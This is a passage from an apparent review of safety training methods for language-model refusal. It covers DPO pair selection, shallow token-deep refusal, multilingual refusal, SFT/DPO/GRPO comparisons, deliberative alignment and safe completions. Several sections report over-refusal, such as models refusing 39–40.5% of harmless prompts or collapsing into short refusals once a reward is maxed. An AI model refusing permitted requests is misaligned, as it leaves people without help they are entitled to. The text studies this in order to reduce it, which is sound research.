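| 30,000 at random | 0.811 | 0.692 |
| 30,000 chosen by DOG-DPO | 0.966 | 0.773 |
| All 259,000 | 0.977 | 0.744 |

On the Llama model, the pairs selected by DOG-DPO produced 95% of the gain from the full dataset, while the same number of random pairs produced 28%. On the smaller Gemma model, the selected pairs did better than the full dataset. This agrees with the theory that pairs need good coverage, although the theory is about covering the answers a policy might write, and DOG-DPO instead selects pairs that would change the policy in different directions.

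A model can score well on safety benchmarks and still refuse too many harmless requests. A rival selection method runs DPO once to identify and remove unstable examples before the real training. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it cut successful attacks to zero on all three of the main attack benchmarks, but the model refused 39% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests in similar styles. Zhang and colleagues report that DOG-DPO, which let slightly more attacks through, didn't have this problem.

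### Is refusal only a few words deep?

Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why refusal can fail when the wording changes. They compared the probabilities that models assign to each token before and after safety training, and found that training mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer. Even a model without safety training will go on to refuse if its answer starts with an apology, but once a safety-trained model has started to comply, it behaves much as it did before that training.

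In a hypothetical example, a safety-trained model opens with a refusal for 98% of harmful requests. It continues with harmful content in 95% of the remaining cases, so it gives harmful answers to 1.9% of the requests. An unfamiliar framing that lowered the rate of refusing openings to 50% would raise this to 47.5%. If training had also taught the model to stop after a bad start, so that it continued with harmful content in only 20% of those cases, the same framing would produce harmful answers to 10% of requests. Qi and colleagues proposed this kind of training, using examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal.

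Several later results fit this account, though none proves it. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if one of ten stock phrases appeared in its first 300 characters, and this rule agreed with a trained classifier on 97–99% of answers. In Brito and colleagues' tests, the average defence rate barely varied across the 21 settings, but it ranged from about 39% to about 7% depending on the class of framing. A model that detected the hateful purpose of a request should have been less sensitive to its framing.

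If refusal is too shallow, methods that give the opening words more weight, such as POET, may be the wrong fix, because they don't help a model recover from a bad start. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) instead tries to replace stock refusals with explanations. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model explains how and why each harmful request is harmful, and the untuned version learns to imitate these explanations. Because each explanation is a whole paragraph about the harm, training can change more than the opening words. However, the model that writes the explanations had already been trained to refuse, so it may fall back on the stock phrases the method is meant to avoid.

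### From one language to another

Models generally refuse harmful requests more reliably in English than in languages with less training data. Brito and colleagues found that the differences between groups in English also appeared in Portuguese but were smaller. The table shows how many percentage points each group's defence rate was above or below the average for that language.

| Target of the prompt | English | Portuguese |
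|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Jewish people | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| People with disabilities | −8.1 | −4.1 |

Brito and colleagues took the hateful statements from separate English and Portuguese collections instead of translating them, since an insult in one language may mean nothing in another. The similar order therefore suggests that the models don't just react to particular English words. But the comparison covers finished models whose training data may have included both languages, so it doesn't show how much English refusal training adds in Portuguese.

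A developer can also train refusal in the new language itself. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) did this for Hausa, a major West African language. After SFT on human-checked examples, the model refused every harmful test prompt but also 40.5% of the harmless ones. Adding DPO cut these false refusals to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt.

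The paper concludes that SFT taught the model how to refuse in Hausa and DPO taught it when to. It attributes the effect to the DPO pairs, which contrast a preferred refusal with a rejected harmful answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because such pairs give the model no direct reason to answer harmless requests more often. DPO also didn't reward good Hausa. After SFT, only 32% of the model's answers to harmful prompts were of high or medium quality, so a developer who can't read Hausa and looked only at the perfect refusal rate would miss the problem.

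On-policy DPO pairs about harmful requests become scarce once SFT has taught the model to refuse them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used over 91,000 examples of refusing harmful prompts for multilingual SFT, but could build only 1,758 DPO pairs from such prompts because the fine-tuned model hardly ever complied with them. The researchers chose not to substitute harmful answers from another model. For harmless prompts, they paired a helpful answer with an unnecessary refusal. These pairs directly train the model to answer, unlike those described in the Hausa paper.

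### The same model, trained three ways

Most of the evidence so far compares versions of one method, but Kim and colleagues compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and similar amounts of computing. They first gave a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters a short round of SFT on about 3,600 answers to harmful prompts. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, had written these answers, each preceded by its reasoning. They then trained the resulting model separately with each of the three methods.

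The reinforcement-learning version, TARS, uses GRPO and a different reward for each type of prompt:

harmful prompt: reward = 1 if the harm score is below 0.1, otherwise 1 − harm score

harmless prompt: reward = sigmoid(helpfulness score)

An outside moderation tool supplies the harm score, and a general-purpose reward model supplies the helpfulness score. For a harmful prompt, an answer with a harm score of 0.4 gets a reward of 0.6, while a flat refusal gets the full 1. For a harmless prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 2 gets 0.88, and a refusal with a score of −2 gets 0.12. Answers get no reward unless they include the reasoning in the right format.

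The harmless prompts were essential. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon reached its maximum, the answers became very short, and the model refused even harmless requests. Xu and colleagues saw the same failure when they trained PPO's reward model only on safety. Kim and colleagues therefore mixed in ordinary requests and the easier OR-Bench prompts, and tried five proportions of harmful prompts, from 10% to 90%.

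The tests used four kinds of manipulative attack from HarmBench and the harmless part of XSTest, whose questions differ from those in OR-Bench. TARS balanced safety and helpfulness better than the versions trained with SFT and DPO and some open models with 8 billion parameters. It also wrote longer reasoning for ambiguous requests than for clear ones. The harmless requests make these tests better evidence than most of the comparisons above, because a model couldn't do well simply by refusing.

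The extra SFT and TARS differed in more than the algorithm. For the extra SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote eight answers to each prompt, to match the number that TARS samples. The SFT model learned from these answers, whereas the TARS model learned from scores given to its own answers. The comparison supports the combination of fresh answers, two outside scorers and a mixture of prompts, but can't show how much each part adds.

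Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, made a similar comparison for safety classifiers, which label a request as safe or harmful but don't answer it. For each of 1,275 difficult prompts, annotators recorded what the user was trying to achieve and whether the request was harmful. Ferrao and colleagues then used these notes to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in different ways and tested it on five outside benchmarks. F1 combines the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches with the share of requests it labels harmful that actually are.

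| Training | Average F1 | F1 on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.749 | 0.904 |
| SFT | 0.792 | 0.908 |
| DPO, selected run | 0.812 | 0.884 |
| GRPO, reward for the right label | 0.818 | 0.904 |
| GRPO, reward for the right label and intention | 0.836 | 0.958 |

The methods rank in the same order as in Kim and colleagues, but DPO's lead over SFT is doubtful. Ferrao and colleagues built ten versions of the DPO pairs, trained a model on each, and selected one by its results on two further datasets. The ten models averaged 0.795, almost the same as SFT. The GRPO model in the final row has a clearer lead, but it also reasoned before giving a label, and a language model judged whether it had understood the user's intention. Even the simpler GRPO version reasoned first, unlike SFT and DPO.

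The three methods corrected different mistakes. GRPO was especially good at fixing cases where SFT had labelled a harmless request harmful because of a suspicious word. DPO more often recognised a harmful request behind a cover story. If the same pattern held for assistants, combining the methods might work better than choosing one. But these results may not carry over, because a classifier only has to recognise harm, while an assistant also has to write a suitable answer.

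### Reasoning about written rules

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. The model first learns from examples whose reasoning refers to the relevant rules. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a judge model with access to the policy rates as appropriate. In principle, this should help with new kinds of request, because a rule can cover cases that no example mentions.

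OpenAI reported that its reasoning models, which were trained with deliberative alignment, resisted manipulation better and over-refused less than earlier models. But deliberative alignment changes the training method, the data and the amount of reasoning at once, and Kim and colleagues point out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed important details of the procedure. The improvement therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning generalises better than DPO.

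*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), an open project, suggests that reasoning about rules doesn't prevent over-refusal by itself. The researchers had language models discuss safety policies to produce training examples, used these for SFT, and then applied DPO. When the researchers chose the DPO pairs by ordinary sampling, the model reached 100% on safety, but its accuracy on the over-refusal test dropped to as low as 51.82%. Their own method of building pairs gave a better balance. As in the experiments without reasoning, the outcome depended on what the pairs contrasted.

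With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training approach that assesses the model's answer rather than the user's request and aims for as much help as possible without dangerous details. Someone who asks how to open a neighbour's front door could get advice on contacting a locksmith or the police, but no instructions for opening the lock. In a simplified version, the reward could be a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. A bare refusal might score 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2, the advice 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.7, and the full instructions 0 × 1.0 = 0. This reward encourages useful safe answers even when the model can't do what the person asked.

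Comparing GPT-5 with its predecessors again mixes the effect of the new reward with the effects of new data and a different model. Safe completions also make the refusal rate less informative, because a model can answer a harmful request safely without refusing it. Researchers have to judge the whole answer. A test that searches the opening for stock refusal phrases would count the advice about the locksmith as a failure.

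Model size can also affect the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the company Reflection in late 2026, describes safety training by reinforcement learning on a deliberate mixture of harmless, ambiguous and harmful tasks. When Reflection increased the model's size from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe, the over-refusal rate fell by 48.7% in relative terms. The pass rate on harmful requests also fell, by 3.1%, which presumably means that the larger model handled slightly fewer of them correctly. The drop in over-refusal is larger than many of the differences between training methods in this field.
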